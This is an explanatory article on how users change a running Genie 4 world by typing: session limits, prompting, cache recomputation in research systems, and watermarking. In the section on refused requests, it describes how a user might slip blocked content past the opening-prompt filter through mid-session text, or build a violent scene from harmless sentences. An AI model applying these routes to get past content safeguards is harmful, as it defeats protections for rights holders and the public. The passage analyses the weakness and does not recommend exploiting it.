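# Changing a running world by text in Genie 4, and the part Gemini plays

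## Genie 4 and how it generates a world as the user moves

Genie 4 is a world model, which predicts how an environment will look and change in response to actions. It was made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The user supplies a description or a picture, and the model generates a moving scene with sound, which the user explores with a keyboard and mouse. While the scene runs, the user can also type a sentence to change it, such as by adding snow or a second person. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the model in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026 and described its steering as powered by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models.

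The opening prompt is the text or image that creates the world before the session starts. Control input consists of the key presses and mouse movements that move the character or camera. Live steering is changing the world with typed text while it is running.

### World models, clip generators and game engines

On screen, a Genie world could pass for a generated film clip or for a video game. It works like neither.

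Clip generators such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora take a prompt and return a finished video. The user has no control once generation begins, as TechSpot noted in its coverage of Project Genie, the web app through which Google offers its Genie models. A clip generator can therefore work on all the frames together and fit the opening seconds to the ending. A world model has no fixed ending because the next second depends on which key the user presses.

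A game engine, the software underneath a conventional video game, responds to key presses. It keeps an explicit list of the objects in the world, with the shape, position and speed of each, along with written rules for gravity, collisions and light. Many times a second, it updates the list and draws a picture of the world. If the player turns away from a barrel, the barrel stays on the list, so the engine draws it in the same place when the player turns back. The engine can add a person by adding an entry to the list, and it saves the game by saving the list.

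Genie 3, the previous model, creates a video that responds to control input, which is not technically a 3D world, according to the press report reposted as aggregoctt's *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*. The same is true of Genie 4. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) that the model generates frames over a rolling window and builds no lasting 3D assets, so users cannot re-enter a world once its session has ended.

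Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft by Decart and Etched, showed what can go wrong without a stored world. Its model generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make the model produce a new world. This probably happened because a screen full of blue sky contains no trace of the village behind the player, so the model has nothing from which to recreate it. Willison credited Genie 2, Google DeepMind's model of December 2024, with at least partly solving the problem.

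Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, describes world models as building "an internal simulation of the environment". The description is fair if it means the model has learned regularities in how water runs and objects fall, but it could mislead readers into picturing a hidden 3D scene that one could open and edit, which Google has not described.

### Generating the next frame from the earlier ones

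Genie 3 is autoregressive, meaning that each new piece of its output depends on the output that already exists. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) compared the design with that of large language models, which write a text one small piece at a time and reread what they have written before adding the next piece. The rolling window that 凤凰网 describes is the same kind of process, so it is reasonable to treat Genie 4 as autoregressive too. Researchers commonly write such a model as a conditional probability:

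$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_t,\, c_t)$$

- $t$ is the number of the current step.
- $x_t$ is the picture that the model generates at that step. It may be a single frame or a block, which is a short group of frames generated together.
- $x_{<t}$ stands for all the frames or blocks before step $t$.
- $a_t$ is the control input at step $t$, such as "forward" or "turn left".
- $c_t$ is the text condition: the text that the video model is following at that moment.
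- $p(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of each possible next picture, given everything to the right of the bar.

This is the general form. Google has not published an equation for Genie 4.

One of Google's example scenes shows a skier on an alpine course. When the user presses the left key, the model receives the frames so far, the key press and the text condition, and generates a frame that continues the slope and turns the view left. The system shows this frame to the user and adds it to the input for the next step. At 24 frames per second, the model has to generate a frame every 42 milliseconds on average. If it worked in blocks of four frames, each block would cover a sixth of a second.

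Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of a whole session:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T,\, c_1,\dots,c_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_t,\, c_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the session. A clip generator models something closer to $p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)$, with no control input and one text for the entire clip. The subscript on $c_t$ means the text can change from one step to the next, which allows live steering. A new text changes only the probabilities of later frames, which must still follow on from the frames the user has already seen.

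The formula is a simplification because it includes earlier key presses and texts only through the frames they helped produce, whereas a real system may also keep them as separate inputs. Context is the earlier frames, inputs and text that the model can draw on when it generates the next frames. A rolling window limits the context, so $x_{<t}$ covers only the most recent stretch of video, and anything older can no longer guide the picture directly. Errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong frame becomes part of the context for the next one. This is one plausible source of drift, the unrequested change in objects or visual details as a session goes on.

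The network connection also matters because each frame depends on $a_t$. Genie 4 cannot generate the next frame until the user has acted, so it cannot send video in advance as a film service can. 凤凰网, relaying an account of Google's implementation guide, reports that Genie 4 responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, or roughly 5 to 12 frames. Typed changes take about one to two seconds to show. The controls stutter noticeably when the round trip to the server takes more than 150 milliseconds. Google runs the developer service only from data centres in the United States, which presumably puts distant users at a disadvantage.

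### From promptable world events to Genie 4

Google DeepMind demonstrated live steering more than a year before subscribers could use it, calling it "promptable world events" when it presented Genie 3 in August 2025. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* listed this as new compared with Genie 2. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the purpose as altering the world by text "on the fly" and modelling counterfactuals, or how a scene would go if something different happened in it. Only a small group of trusted testers had access at that stage.

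When Google opened the Project Genie web app on 29 January 2026, it had not yet implemented the editing of running simulations that it had shown earlier, TechSpot reported. The app was available to people in the United States who paid for Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI subscription (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* adds that users had to be at least 18, and lists a "remixing" tool for changing existing worlds, which is different from changing a world as it runs.

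Genie 4 made typed changes a central feature again. Google released it only to trusted testers in October 2026. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that it was open to "eligible" Ultra subscribers and that subscribers to the cheaper Google AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. Google's post, as quoted by the Japanese site らぼまる in *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), tells users that they can "now prompt mid-session to change the world" they created.

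AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that Genie 3 gained "real-time events" in the same update. These look like the promptable events of August 2025, reaching subscribers fifteen months later, although AlternativeTo does not describe how they work. Genie 4 is therefore no longer the only model in Project Genie that allows live changes, and a user's report that a change worked or failed means little unless it names the model.

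### Access, picture quality and session length

Developers got access on 19 November, a day after subscribers, through the Gemini API, which lets outside software call Google's models, and Google AI Studio, a web tool for building on them. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) advertises worlds in 720p, a modest high-definition resolution. 凤凰网 reports that they run at 24 frames per second and only in widescreen. Google DeepMind had reported the same resolution and frame rate for Genie 3.

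There is no free tier for developers. Depending on their payment level, they can run two, five or ten sessions at once and make 50, 250 or 1,000 requests a day. Video with sound costs about 6.05 US dollars a minute. 凤凰网 reports that closing the web page does not immediately stop the generation or the billing. The world keeps running without a viewer until the developer's software sends a command to end it.

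Google's statements about session length seem to contradict one another. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), a summary of the November post, gives the figures for Genie 3 in Project Genie. Google DeepMind's undated model page, *Genie 4*, gives the lowest figure for the new model.

| Date | Model | Length | What the figure describes | Source |
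|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Genie 2 | up to 60 seconds | theoretical limit, with errors often much earlier | Engadget |
| August 2025 | Genie 3 | several minutes | running time before visible faults | Engadget |
| Before 18 November 2026 | Genie 3 in Project Genie | 60 seconds | limit for one generation | overfeed.news |
| October 2026 | Genie 4 | up to two minutes | time for which a scene stays consistent | Gangwar |
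| From 18 November 2026 | Genie 3 in Project Genie | up to three minutes | limit for one generation | overfeed.news |
| From 19 November 2026 | Genie 4 for developers | 120 seconds | session cap, with the best results in the first 45 to 90 seconds | 凤凰网 |
| Undated | Genie 4 | around a minute | continuous interaction that the model supports | Google DeepMind |

Gangwar's report of the October announcement calls two minutes "double Genie 3's limit". That is true only of the 60 seconds that Project Genie then allowed, since DeepMind had claimed several minutes for Genie 3 itself. Three weeks later, it was no longer true of Project Genie either. Ultra subscribers can now spend up to three minutes in a Genie 3 world, while the longest figure for Genie 4 is two. The report compared a new model with an old product setting, so it is poor evidence that Genie 4 can keep a world consistent for longer.

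Genie 4's own limit is given as both "around a minute" and two minutes, probably because the two figures measure different things. The developer service cuts the session off at 120 seconds. The minute is closer to how long the scene holds up well, and it falls within the developer guidance of 45 to 90 seconds. Google has not stated this distinction. If this reading is right, Gangwar is too generous in saying that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, and anyone planning a sequence of typed changes can count on only about a minute. Google DeepMind's demonstration videos can't be used to check this because, although they were recorded in real-time sessions, the company says it shortened them.

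### What Google has not disclosed

Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page does not mention a technical report or a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. The page has a candid list of limitations and a short statement that the company ran internal safety evaluations before release. It does not describe the training data or give the model's size, context length or number of frames per block. It also does not explain how control input and typed text enter the network, or how often a typed change produces what the user asked for.

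According to Google DeepMind's page, Genie 4 "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family", and Gemini Omni, a Google model that generates video, "anchors" the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. This wording fits several very different designs. Engineers could have started from Omni's trained network or used its videos as training material, or Omni could do some work during each session.

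Google bills each frame as 240 tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure input and output. A session that runs to the 120-second cap has 2,880 frames, billed as 691,200 tokens. The billing unit is a commercial choice and need not match anything inside the network, so we can't use these figures to infer how the model represents a picture or how much video fits into its context.

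## What a user can change by typing: weather, camera, people and objects

A typed change counts as live steering only if the world is already running and keeps running. For example, if someone types "it starts to snow" when a skier is halfway down a course, the skier should continue from that point as the snow begins.

A user can describe any place in an opening prompt because the world has no history yet, while live text has to fit the place already on the screen. Control input also acts on a running world, but without text. Dragging the mouse to look up at the mountains is control input, while typing "look up at the mountains" is steering, even if both produce the same picture.

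Remixing happens between sessions. In January 2026, Rivas and colleagues described it as building on the prompts of an existing world to make a new version. The new world starts without any frames from the old one. Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie* says that regenerating a world can give different results even from the same prompts. Someone who remixes the ski world to add snow will get a snowy ski course, but probably with different gates and mountains.

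| What the user does | When | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an opening prompt | before the session | nothing exists yet |
| Edits the preview | before the session | a still image of the world |
| Gives control input | during the session | the movement of the character or camera |
| Steers live | during the session | the text that the running model follows |
| Remixes | between sessions | the prompts of an existing world |

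### A session in Project Genie

As of October 2026, the help page covers the Genie 3 version of the app. When demand is high, the user waits for a turn and then has 30 seconds to create a world. The user describes the environment in one text field and the character in another. The user can also pick a location in Google's Street View and give it a style, or click "Roll the dice" for a surprise. After choosing a first-person or third-person view, the user sees a still image of the world and can add, change or remove parts of it. The world appears a few moments after the user clicks "Next".

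Inside the world, the W, A, S and D keys move the character, the spacebar makes it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. A progress bar shows how much time is left. Afterwards, the user can download a video of the session.

Genie 4 keeps the preview and adds the ability to change the running world by typing. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* treats "live events and sound" as a separate part of prompting, alongside the opening scene and the preview image. Many of the prompts on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 model page still have the two fields, "Environment" and "Character". The character can be an object, such as a watermelon on a stone plinth in one demonstration and a long stream of pink satin winding through a meadow in another.

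The guide recommends short declarative sentences and, for live steering, "one clear action or scene change at a time". Google's FAQ for its Labs tools also recommends using English, because results in other languages may be worse.

Typing takes up a good part of a short session. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs nine seconds for a six-word sentence, and the change takes another second or two to show. A Genie 4 world holds up well for about a minute, which allows five or six changes but leaves little time to look at them. If the Genie 4 version keeps the old movement keys, the user also can't walk and type at once, since the W in "wolf" would otherwise move the character forward. Google does not explain in the help page or the prompt guide how the app separates typing from movement.

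### Weather and light

Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, calls the typed changes "freeform edits". Users can ask for anything rather than choosing from a menu of effects, although Google's examples repeatedly involve weather, camera, people and objects.

Google DeepMind's model page demonstrates most of these changes, but it shows only the opening prompts beside the videos, not what users typed later. The scenes below are Google's, and the typed changes are illustrative examples.

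One scene shows a crowned crane walking across snow under a clear dusk sky. If the user types "a blizzard blows in", the sky has to darken, the horizon should disappear, and the wind should ruffle the crane's feathers and drown out its steps. The crane must remain the same bird, in the same place and in mid-stride, on ground of the same shape. Nearly every pixel changes, so "the rest stays the same" refers to the objects a viewer would recognise in the picture.

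LingBot-World, an open world model that the robotics company Robbyant released in January 2026, separates global events of this kind from local ones. A global event, such as nightfall or winter, changes the whole environment, while a local event adds or alters something in one part of the scene. The distinction is useful because a global change can fail by missing part of the scene, such as a wall that stays sunlit in a thunderstorm, while a local change can fail by spreading, so that a request for a red car also turns the houses red. LingBot-World is a closer comparison for Genie 4 than a clip generator because it runs in real time, at 16 frames per second with a delay of under a second. Google has not said whether Genie 4 treats the two kinds of event differently.

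Some requests belong to both kinds. Google's demonstration of a Japanese railway station in the 1980s has a crowded platform and a long red train on the nearest track. If the user types "snow settles on the station", snow should appear on the train's roof, the hills and any open stretch of platform, but not under a canopy or on the side or inside of a carriage. A game engine could work this out by checking which surfaces in its list face upwards and have nothing above them. Genie 4 has only the picture and whatever it has learned about snow from video, so it must infer from appearance which surfaces are open to the sky.

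The snow also has to build up over time, including on surfaces the camera hasn't yet reached. If the user walks to the far end of the platform half a minute later, the model must generate a bench for the first time with the right depth of snow on it. The word "snow" can also mean either snow in the air or snow on the ground. Two short prompts, "snow is falling" and then "snow covers the roofs", would follow Google's advice and be less ambiguous.

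A whole-scene change may also contradict the opening prompt. The prompt for Google's stained-glass landscape requires everything to remain glass or crystal "at all times", including the water and the sky. If the user types "it starts to rain", it is unclear whether the drops should be water or glass. The answer may depend on whether the new text replaces the opening prompt or is added to it, which the next section covers under text conditioning.

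### Moving the camera by text

Unlike a change in the weather, a camera move changes the whole picture but should leave the world unchanged.

In another of Google's scenes, a man in a loose brown suit plays the saxophone on a platform floating in a misty lake. The opening prompt lets the camera move independently of him. If the user types "the camera rises and looks straight down", the model has to show the top of the platform, the man's head and shoulders, and the lake from above. Earlier frames showed some of these surfaces only at an angle and others not at all. The model must invent the unseen surfaces and keep them the same if the camera returns. The tree in the scene must stay on the same side of the man, and he should keep playing without a jump in the tune.

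Typed text can express camera moves that are awkward or impossible with keys, such as "a close-up of his hands" or "circle the platform slowly". But Google's prompt guide tells users to set first-person or third-person view in the opening prompt, and doesn't say whether live text can switch between them. In one demonstration, the opening prompt for a dragon race specifies the rider's own view and excludes every external angle. If a user then typed "show the rider from behind", that would contradict the opening prompt.

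Google's model page and prompt guide give no rule for a typed camera move that conflicts with the keyboard. Suppose the user types "the camera turns right" while holding the key that turns it left. The model receives "left" through the control input $a_t$ and "right" through the text condition $c_t$ at the same step, and the general equation gives neither priority. The camera could follow the key, follow the text, or stay almost still because the two inputs partly cancel out.

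The two inputs also last for different lengths of time. A key press ends when the user lets go, but a typed instruction such as "The camera circles the platform" has no such end, so it may keep moving the camera after the user wants to look elsewhere. A sensible design would probably let the keyboard override the text and treat a typed camera move as finished after one turn or one circuit. Users can test what Genie 4 does by typing a turn and then holding the opposite key. They would need to repeat the test in several worlds, since one result could come from the particular scene.

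### Adding people and objects

The opening prompt for Google's rowboat scene asks for a small, empty boat with three bench seats, seen from directly above. Suppose the user types "a woman is sitting in the boat". The model has to draw her from above, at a size that fits the bench, with the same dappled sunlight on her as on the wood. Her weight should make the boat sit a little lower. Otherwise, the boat, the lily pads and the camera should stay as they were.

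The sentence doesn't specify how she gets there. She could appear on the bench from one frame to the next, which would match the text but look like a fault, or she could swim up and climb in, which would take several seconds. People in ordinary footage rarely appear suddenly in the middle of the picture, so a model that learned from video may do better when someone enters from the edge of the frame or from behind an object. "A duck swims in from the left" is probably easier for the model than "there is a duck".

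Adding something can also contradict the opening prompt. The prompt for one of Google's underwater scenes includes "exactly two axolotls, no more". If the user later types "a third axolotl swims past", that is presumably what they now want. But a model that still follows the opening prompt could leave out the third axolotl, or add it and remove one of the others to keep the count at two.

Google DeepMind warns on the model page that legible writing, such as the lettering on a sign, often appears only if it was in the initial description of the world. A user who wants a café with its name over the door is therefore more likely to get readable letters by putting the name in the opening prompt than by typing it halfway through the session.

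#### A person behind the camera

If the user types "a woman is standing behind me" and the model follows the sentence correctly, nothing on the screen changes, though a footstep or a cough may come from the speakers. When the user turns round ten seconds later, the woman should be there.

Adding a woman behind the camera is harder than adding one in plain view, because she exists only in the text. When a woman appears in the boat, the following frames show her, and the model can copy her forward from its context. If the system stops using the text after a few seconds, the model has no information about the woman behind the camera when the user turns. If it keeps using the text, each new frame is more likely to show a woman, and she may appear in front of the camera instead.

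The user can get around this difficulty by turning before typing, or by typing "a woman walks past me from behind", which soon brings her into view.

#### A dog by one of two doors

"A dog is sitting by the door" is a clear request in a room with one door. In a room with two, a dog by either door would match the text. If the model is equally likely to choose either, a user who had the left-hand door in mind will get the other one half the time. With two independent choices of this kind, such as a dog by the door and a ball next to the chair in a room with two doors and two chairs, the result would match the user's intention only a quarter of the time.

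Extra words help most when they describe something that stays true as the camera moves, or that fits only one object or person. "The green door" is safer than "the left door", which depends on where the camera is pointing, because the user may turn before the change takes effect. Google's opening prompt for the railway station describes one character as the "only railway inspector", so a user can type "the inspector looks at his watch" and be fairly sure who will do it. "The man picks up his suitcase" could apply to dozens of people on the platform.

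Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *The World is Your Canvas*, argue that text alone is too imprecise about where and when things should happen. Their system, WorldCanvas, lets the user write a sentence and draw on the picture the path an object should follow. The spacing of the path's points sets the object's speed, and the user can mark points as hidden so that the object enters, leaves or passes behind something at a chosen moment. A reference image can show what the object should look like. The model gives each sentence more weight in the region around its path, so two people can follow different instructions without the model swapping them.

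This would settle which of the two doors the user means, since they could end the dog's path at the one on the left. The WorldCanvas videos show several characters interacting, objects entering and leaving, and objects that look the same when they come back into view. However, WorldCanvas produces a clip from instructions the user prepares in advance, and a running world would keep changing while the user drew. Google DeepMind lists only keyboard, mouse and text as the inputs in its Genie 4 recordings, so a user has to resolve the ambiguity in words.

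DreamX-World, another research system, is trained to handle requests that involve several objects and events at once. The model has to produce everything requested and match each action to the right object. For example, it fails the request "The dog barks and the cat jumps off the chair" if the dog jumps. Google's advice to prompt one change at a time suggests that combined requests are less reliable in Genie 4 too, although the guide gives no success rates for single or combined requests.

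### Directing events and speech

According to the prompt guide, users can also direct what characters do and say. At the railway station, "the inspector blows his whistle" directs one character's action and leaves the weather, the camera and the set of objects unchanged. His face and uniform must stay the same while his arm and mouth move. Some passengers should probably look round, and the whistle should sound as it reaches his lips.

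Sound enriches the events a user directs, but it also makes them easier to get wrong. Genie 4 adds background noise without being prompted, according to Gangwar, and its dialogue adapts as the scene changes, so characters can talk to one another or react to events around them. Google DeepMind says on the model page that they can also "speak directly with you". Users would presumably type their side of the conversation, as Google does not list a microphone among the inputs. It is unclear whether a user can dictate a character's exact words. The prompt "the inspector announces a delay" leaves the wording to the model, while "the inspector says the 9.15 will leave at 9.40" tests whether the model speaks the numbers correctly.

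In its list of limitations, Google DeepMind describes the accuracy of real-time audio as a subject of continuing research and interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved challenge. The safest kind of event to request is therefore a single gesture by one character.

Other events need several steps in the right order. One demonstration begins with a magician beside an open wooden box with a peacock standing in it. To make the peacock vanish, the magician would have to cover the box, do something, and then uncover it with the bird gone. For events like this, a Gemini model acts as the guiding agent, splitting the goal into steps and revising them based on what happens in the scene.

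### Requests that Google refuses

Google DeepMind says Genie 4 has "strict safety guardrails" in line with those of its other models, but the Genie 4 model page doesn't list forbidden changes. The Project Genie help page refers users to Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers the company's generative products in general. The policy bans sexually explicit content, hate speech, the incitement of violence and material that exploits children or promotes terrorism. It also bans impersonating a real person to deceive, and violating privacy or intellectual property rights. According to the help page, Project Genie also has precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people.

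These rules concern content, so they cover text that a user types mid-session as well as the opening prompt. The policy prohibits content that facilitates violence, but Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific purposes. A user who types "the knight strikes the dragon with a sword" can't tell from the policy whether the change will go through.

TechSpot reported that when The Verge tested the Genie 3 version in January 2026, the app at first produced worlds that resembled Super Mario and The Legend of Zelda. Google's filters later blocked such prompts because other companies own the characters. A user could try to get around a filter on the opening prompt by starting with a plain cartoon landscape and then typing "a plumber in a red cap runs in".

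That would work only if Google checked live text less strictly than opening prompts, or not at all. Google does not say on the model page, in the prompt guide or on the help page whether it checks each new text before Genie 4 receives it, whether a filter checks the generated video, or whether a refused request ends the session or has no effect.

Google probably checks more than the opening prompt, because otherwise users could easily get past the filter by adding prohibited content once the world is running. Checking each sentence separately could still miss a violent scene built from harmless sentences, such as "A man lies down on the pavement" followed by "a red puddle spreads across the pavement." Catching this would require checking new text together with earlier prompts, or checking the frames themselves. In its FAQ, Google says that it has added "multiple layers of protection" to its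 Labs tools and that some risk remains. It may suspend an account after repeated violations.

Users may find it hard to recognise a refusal. The help page gives several reasons why the app might fail to create a world, including a policy breach, too many users at once and, for real places, an unsupported location. With live steering, the model may also receive the text but fail to carry it out. If a user asks for a crowd and none appears, the model has most likely failed, whereas a request for a famous politician is more likely to have been blocked. Rephrasing the request in neutral terms, such as "a man in a dark suit", is a rough way to tell the two apart.

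### SynthID and the origin of a recording

Google DeepMind says that all video and audio from Genie 4 carry SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content. SynthID embeds a signal in the pictures and sound that software can detect but people cannot see or hear. Genie 4 generates frames the same way before and after a typed change, so the watermark should cover the whole session.

Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford group that works on the authenticity of digital records, criticised Genie 3 in February because its worlds came without content credentials. A content credential is a signed record attached to a file that shows where the material came from and how it was made. If someone posted a walk through a generated historical scene without explanation, a journalist could not use the file's metadata to tell it from footage of a real place.

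SynthID partly addresses this criticism. A content credential is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it is lost if someone films the screen or uploads the video to a site that strips such data. A watermark is part of the picture, so it is more likely to survive, although Google DeepMind's model page gives no detection rates for Genie 4. But a credential can hold more information. For example, it could record that a session began with a photograph of a real street and that the user typed "smoke rises from the building" after 20 seconds. Google DeepMind says that SynthID identifies the recording as AI-generated, but does not say that the watermark stores the opening image or the typed changes.

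## How new text changes video that is already being generated

Suppose the skier in Google's demonstration is halfway down the course when the user types "it starts to snow". The text condition changes from $c$, which describes a clear winter day, to $c'$, which includes snow. The rest of the generation formula, including the earlier frames, stays the same.

In open systems that generate video block by block, the change happens roughly in this order:

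1. A text encoder, a network that converts words into lists of numbers, encodes the new text.
2. The model finishes the block it has already started, still following $c$.
3. It generates the next block from the earlier frames, the latest control input and $c'$.
4. The system shows this block to the user and adds it to the context.
5. The model generates the following block from $c'$ and a context that now contains the first snowflakes.

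Google has not published the order of steps inside Genie 4, but any real-time model has to leave the video it has already generated unchanged. *拉爆游戏引擎？* (2026), an analysis of Genie 4 by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, notes that such a model cannot regenerate the whole history each time an instruction arrives.

Snow is probably hardest to produce in the first block after the text changes, because every earlier frame shows clear air and only the text describes snow. Once a few flakes have appeared, the context and the text both make more snow likely. If the first blocks come out clear, they become part of the context and make snow less likely in later blocks.

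### Whether new text replaces the opening prompt

The user types four words, but $c'$ may contain many more. A system could use the new sentence alone, add it to the opening prompt, or have a language model rewrite the description of the whole scene.

Whether the system adds new text to the opening prompt or replaces the prompt matters when the two conflict, as with rain in the stained-glass landscape or a third axolotl in the river. If the system adds "it starts to rain" to the prompt, the rule about glass still applies, so the drops should be glass. If the new sentence replaces the prompt, only the look of the earlier frames steers the video towards glass drops. Replacement works better for the axolotls because it removes the requirement for exactly two. A language model could handle both scenes by rewriting each prompt, keeping the rule about glass in the first and changing two axolotls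 to three in the second.

Zing-0.5, an open world model from SeedLeap.ai, replaces the old prompt with the new one, so each stretch of video draws only on its own prompt (Zing Team, 2026). The captions in its training data describe an event together with the relevant scene, subject and viewpoint, so a new prompt can repeat whatever should stay the same.

Google DeepMind's model page says Gemini works "behind the scenes to interpret prompts". This could fit a system that rewrites the description, but the page does not say what text reaches Genie 4. Users could look for clues by writing an opening prompt that places a windmill behind the starting point, then typing an unrelated change before they turn round. If the windmill appears less often than in equally long sessions without a typed change, the new text has probably displaced the opening prompt.

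### Why the old scene lingers

The open systems in this section generate video by diffusion. The network starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by the context and the text. It works on a compressed version of the video, in which one "latent frame" stands for several ordinary frames, and it divides each latent frame into small patches.

Attention is the operation that brings information to a patch from elsewhere. For patch $i$, the network computes

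$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

- $q_i$ is the query, a list of numbers that represents what information would be useful for patch $i$.
- $k_j$ is the key of item $j$, a list that the network compares with the query.
- $v_j$ is the value of item $j$, which is the information it can contribute.
- $w_{ij}$ is the weight of item $j$. The weights add up to 1, and a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight.
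- $d$ is the length of the query and key lists.
- $o_i$ is the result, a weighted average of the values.

In a self-attention layer, a patch of sky above the skier receives information from other patches, including patches of the same sky in earlier frames, when it was blue. In a cross-attention layer, the patch receives information from pieces of the text condition, such as the word "snow". The network alternates between the two kinds of layer and combines their results.

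The system can store the keys and values of finished frames in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again for every block, which saves a lot of time. *LongLive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that generates long videos while the user supplies new prompts. It reports that SkyReels-V2, a video model that cannot use a KV cache, takes about 50 minutes to generate one minute of video on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

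The cache can also make a model respond late to new text. While the model was generating the clear-sky frames, cross-attention mixed the old text into every patch. The next self-attention layer computed its keys and values from that mixture, and the system stored them. When the user types "it starts to snow", the encoder supplies the new text, but the stored keys and values still contain information from the old text.

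The old scene therefore affects the new block through both the appearance of the earlier frames and leftover text. The appearance should carry over so that the same skier stays on the same slope, but the leftover text should have no effect because the user has changed the instruction. The stored numbers combine the two, so the system cannot simply delete the text and keep the picture.

The old text's influence fades only slowly as the old frames leave the rolling window. Blocks generated in the meantime draw on the old keys and values, so they probably carry some of that influence into later blocks.

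### Clearing, keeping or recomputing the stored states

A system could clear the cache when the text changes. The model would then follow the new text closely, but it would have lost the skier and the slope, so the picture would jump. LongLive avoids both the jump and the delay by recomputing the cache. It runs its most recently generated frames through the network again with the new text and stores the resulting keys and values. This replaces the old text mixed into the stored states with $c'$ without changing the frames.

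Yang and colleagues compared the three treatments on ten-second videos in which the prompt changed after five seconds. They measured how consistent the background and main subject stayed, and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to check whether the video followed its prompt.

| Cache when the prompt changes | Background consistency | Subject consistency | Match with the text |
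|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 92.75 | 89.59 | 28.95 |
| Kept unchanged | 94.77 | 93.69 | 25.92 |
| Recomputed | 94.81 | 94.04 | 27.87 |

Keeping the cache lowers text match by about three points compared with clearing it. Recomputing recovers roughly two-thirds of that loss and keeps the subject as stable as before. The paper's caption to some sample frames calls the result "full new-prompt compliance", which is more than the scores support. Clearing the cache is an unfair standard for text match, though, because a model with no earlier frames to continue can draw whatever best suits the new prompt.

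The model must also be trained on this procedure. Yang and colleagues used 60-second sequences in which the prompt changed once, at a random point between 5 and 55 seconds, and they recomputed the cache at that point. A language model wrote the follow-up prompts. The finished system can handle several prompt changes by recomputing the cache each time.

A longer test used 160 one-minute videos, each with six prompts lasting ten seconds apiece. LongLive's text-match score was 28.85 during the first prompt, 25.68 during the second and about 24.3 by the end. This suggests later prompts have less effect than the first, even with a recomputed cache. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, since later prompts often ask for small actions, such as closing the eyes, that a picture-matching score can easily miss. Yang and colleagues ran an earlier model, Self-Forcing, on the same prompts, and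 its score fell further, to 23.19.

Recomputing the cache adds about 6% to the time LongLive needs to generate a ten-second video with one change. LongLive's videos run at 16 frames per second, and it can generate 20.7 frames per second on one H100, so ten seconds of video takes about 7.7 seconds and the recomputation adds a little under half a second. In a live session, the whole delay would come at the moment of the change, and the picture might freeze briefly unless the system had finished frames in reserve.

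LongLive has no keyboard control, so its user can direct the video but not walk around in it. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy, 2026) added keyboard and mouse control to LongLive and kept its method of recomputing the cache. In the paper's demonstration, the user is exploring a coast when a new prompt adds a tsunami to the same scene without a restart.

DreamForge-World uses separately trained control modules for first-person and third-person views, and the user chooses one before the session. If the session started in first person, typing "show the rider from behind" could change the picture, but the first-person module would still handle the key presses. Google has not described Genie 4's control modules, so Genie 4 may handle this differently.

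### Training on videos in which the text changes

Zing-0.5 uses a simpler method than LongLive. When the user types a new prompt, it replaces the stored keys and values of the text but keeps those of the earlier frames. According to LongLive, keeping them should leave traces of the old prompt in the cache and slow the video's response to the new one.

Training may reduce the problem. The Zing Team trained on connected videos with several captions, including clips in which one event follows another and gameplay in which the player keeps moving as the caption changes. In these videos, the correct continuation follows the new caption even though the context comes from the old one, so a model trained on enough of them could learn to give the current text more weight. The Zing Team does not compare its method with a recomputed cache, so it is unclear how much delay remains.

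Another difficulty is that events last longer than blocks. In one recorded session, the user steers a sled with the keyboard and types instructions telling the rider to cheer and open an umbrella. Opening an umbrella may take two or three seconds, while a Zing-0.5 block lasts two-thirds of a second. Training that assessed each block separately could reward a plausible arm movement that never leads to an open umbrella.

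The Zing Team therefore trained a "teacher" model that generates all the video for one prompt at once, so it can fit the beginning of a movement to its end. As in a live session, it can draw on video from earlier prompts but not later ones. The teacher would be too slow to use live because it has to produce all the video for a prompt before showing any of it.

Users interact with a faster "student" model, which generates one block at a time in four denoising steps. It is trained through a form of distillation, which transfers the abilities of a slow model to a fast one. The student generates videos from its own earlier frames, and training adjusts it so that the range of videos it produces comes closer to the teacher's. This also trains it to continue from frames that contain its own errors.

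Typed changes also influenced how Zing-0.5 handles the keyboard. Some world models convert key presses into a running estimate of the camera's position. A typed instruction can move the viewpoint without a key press, so the estimate no longer matches the picture. Zing-0.5 avoids this by passing the keys and their strength directly to the model.

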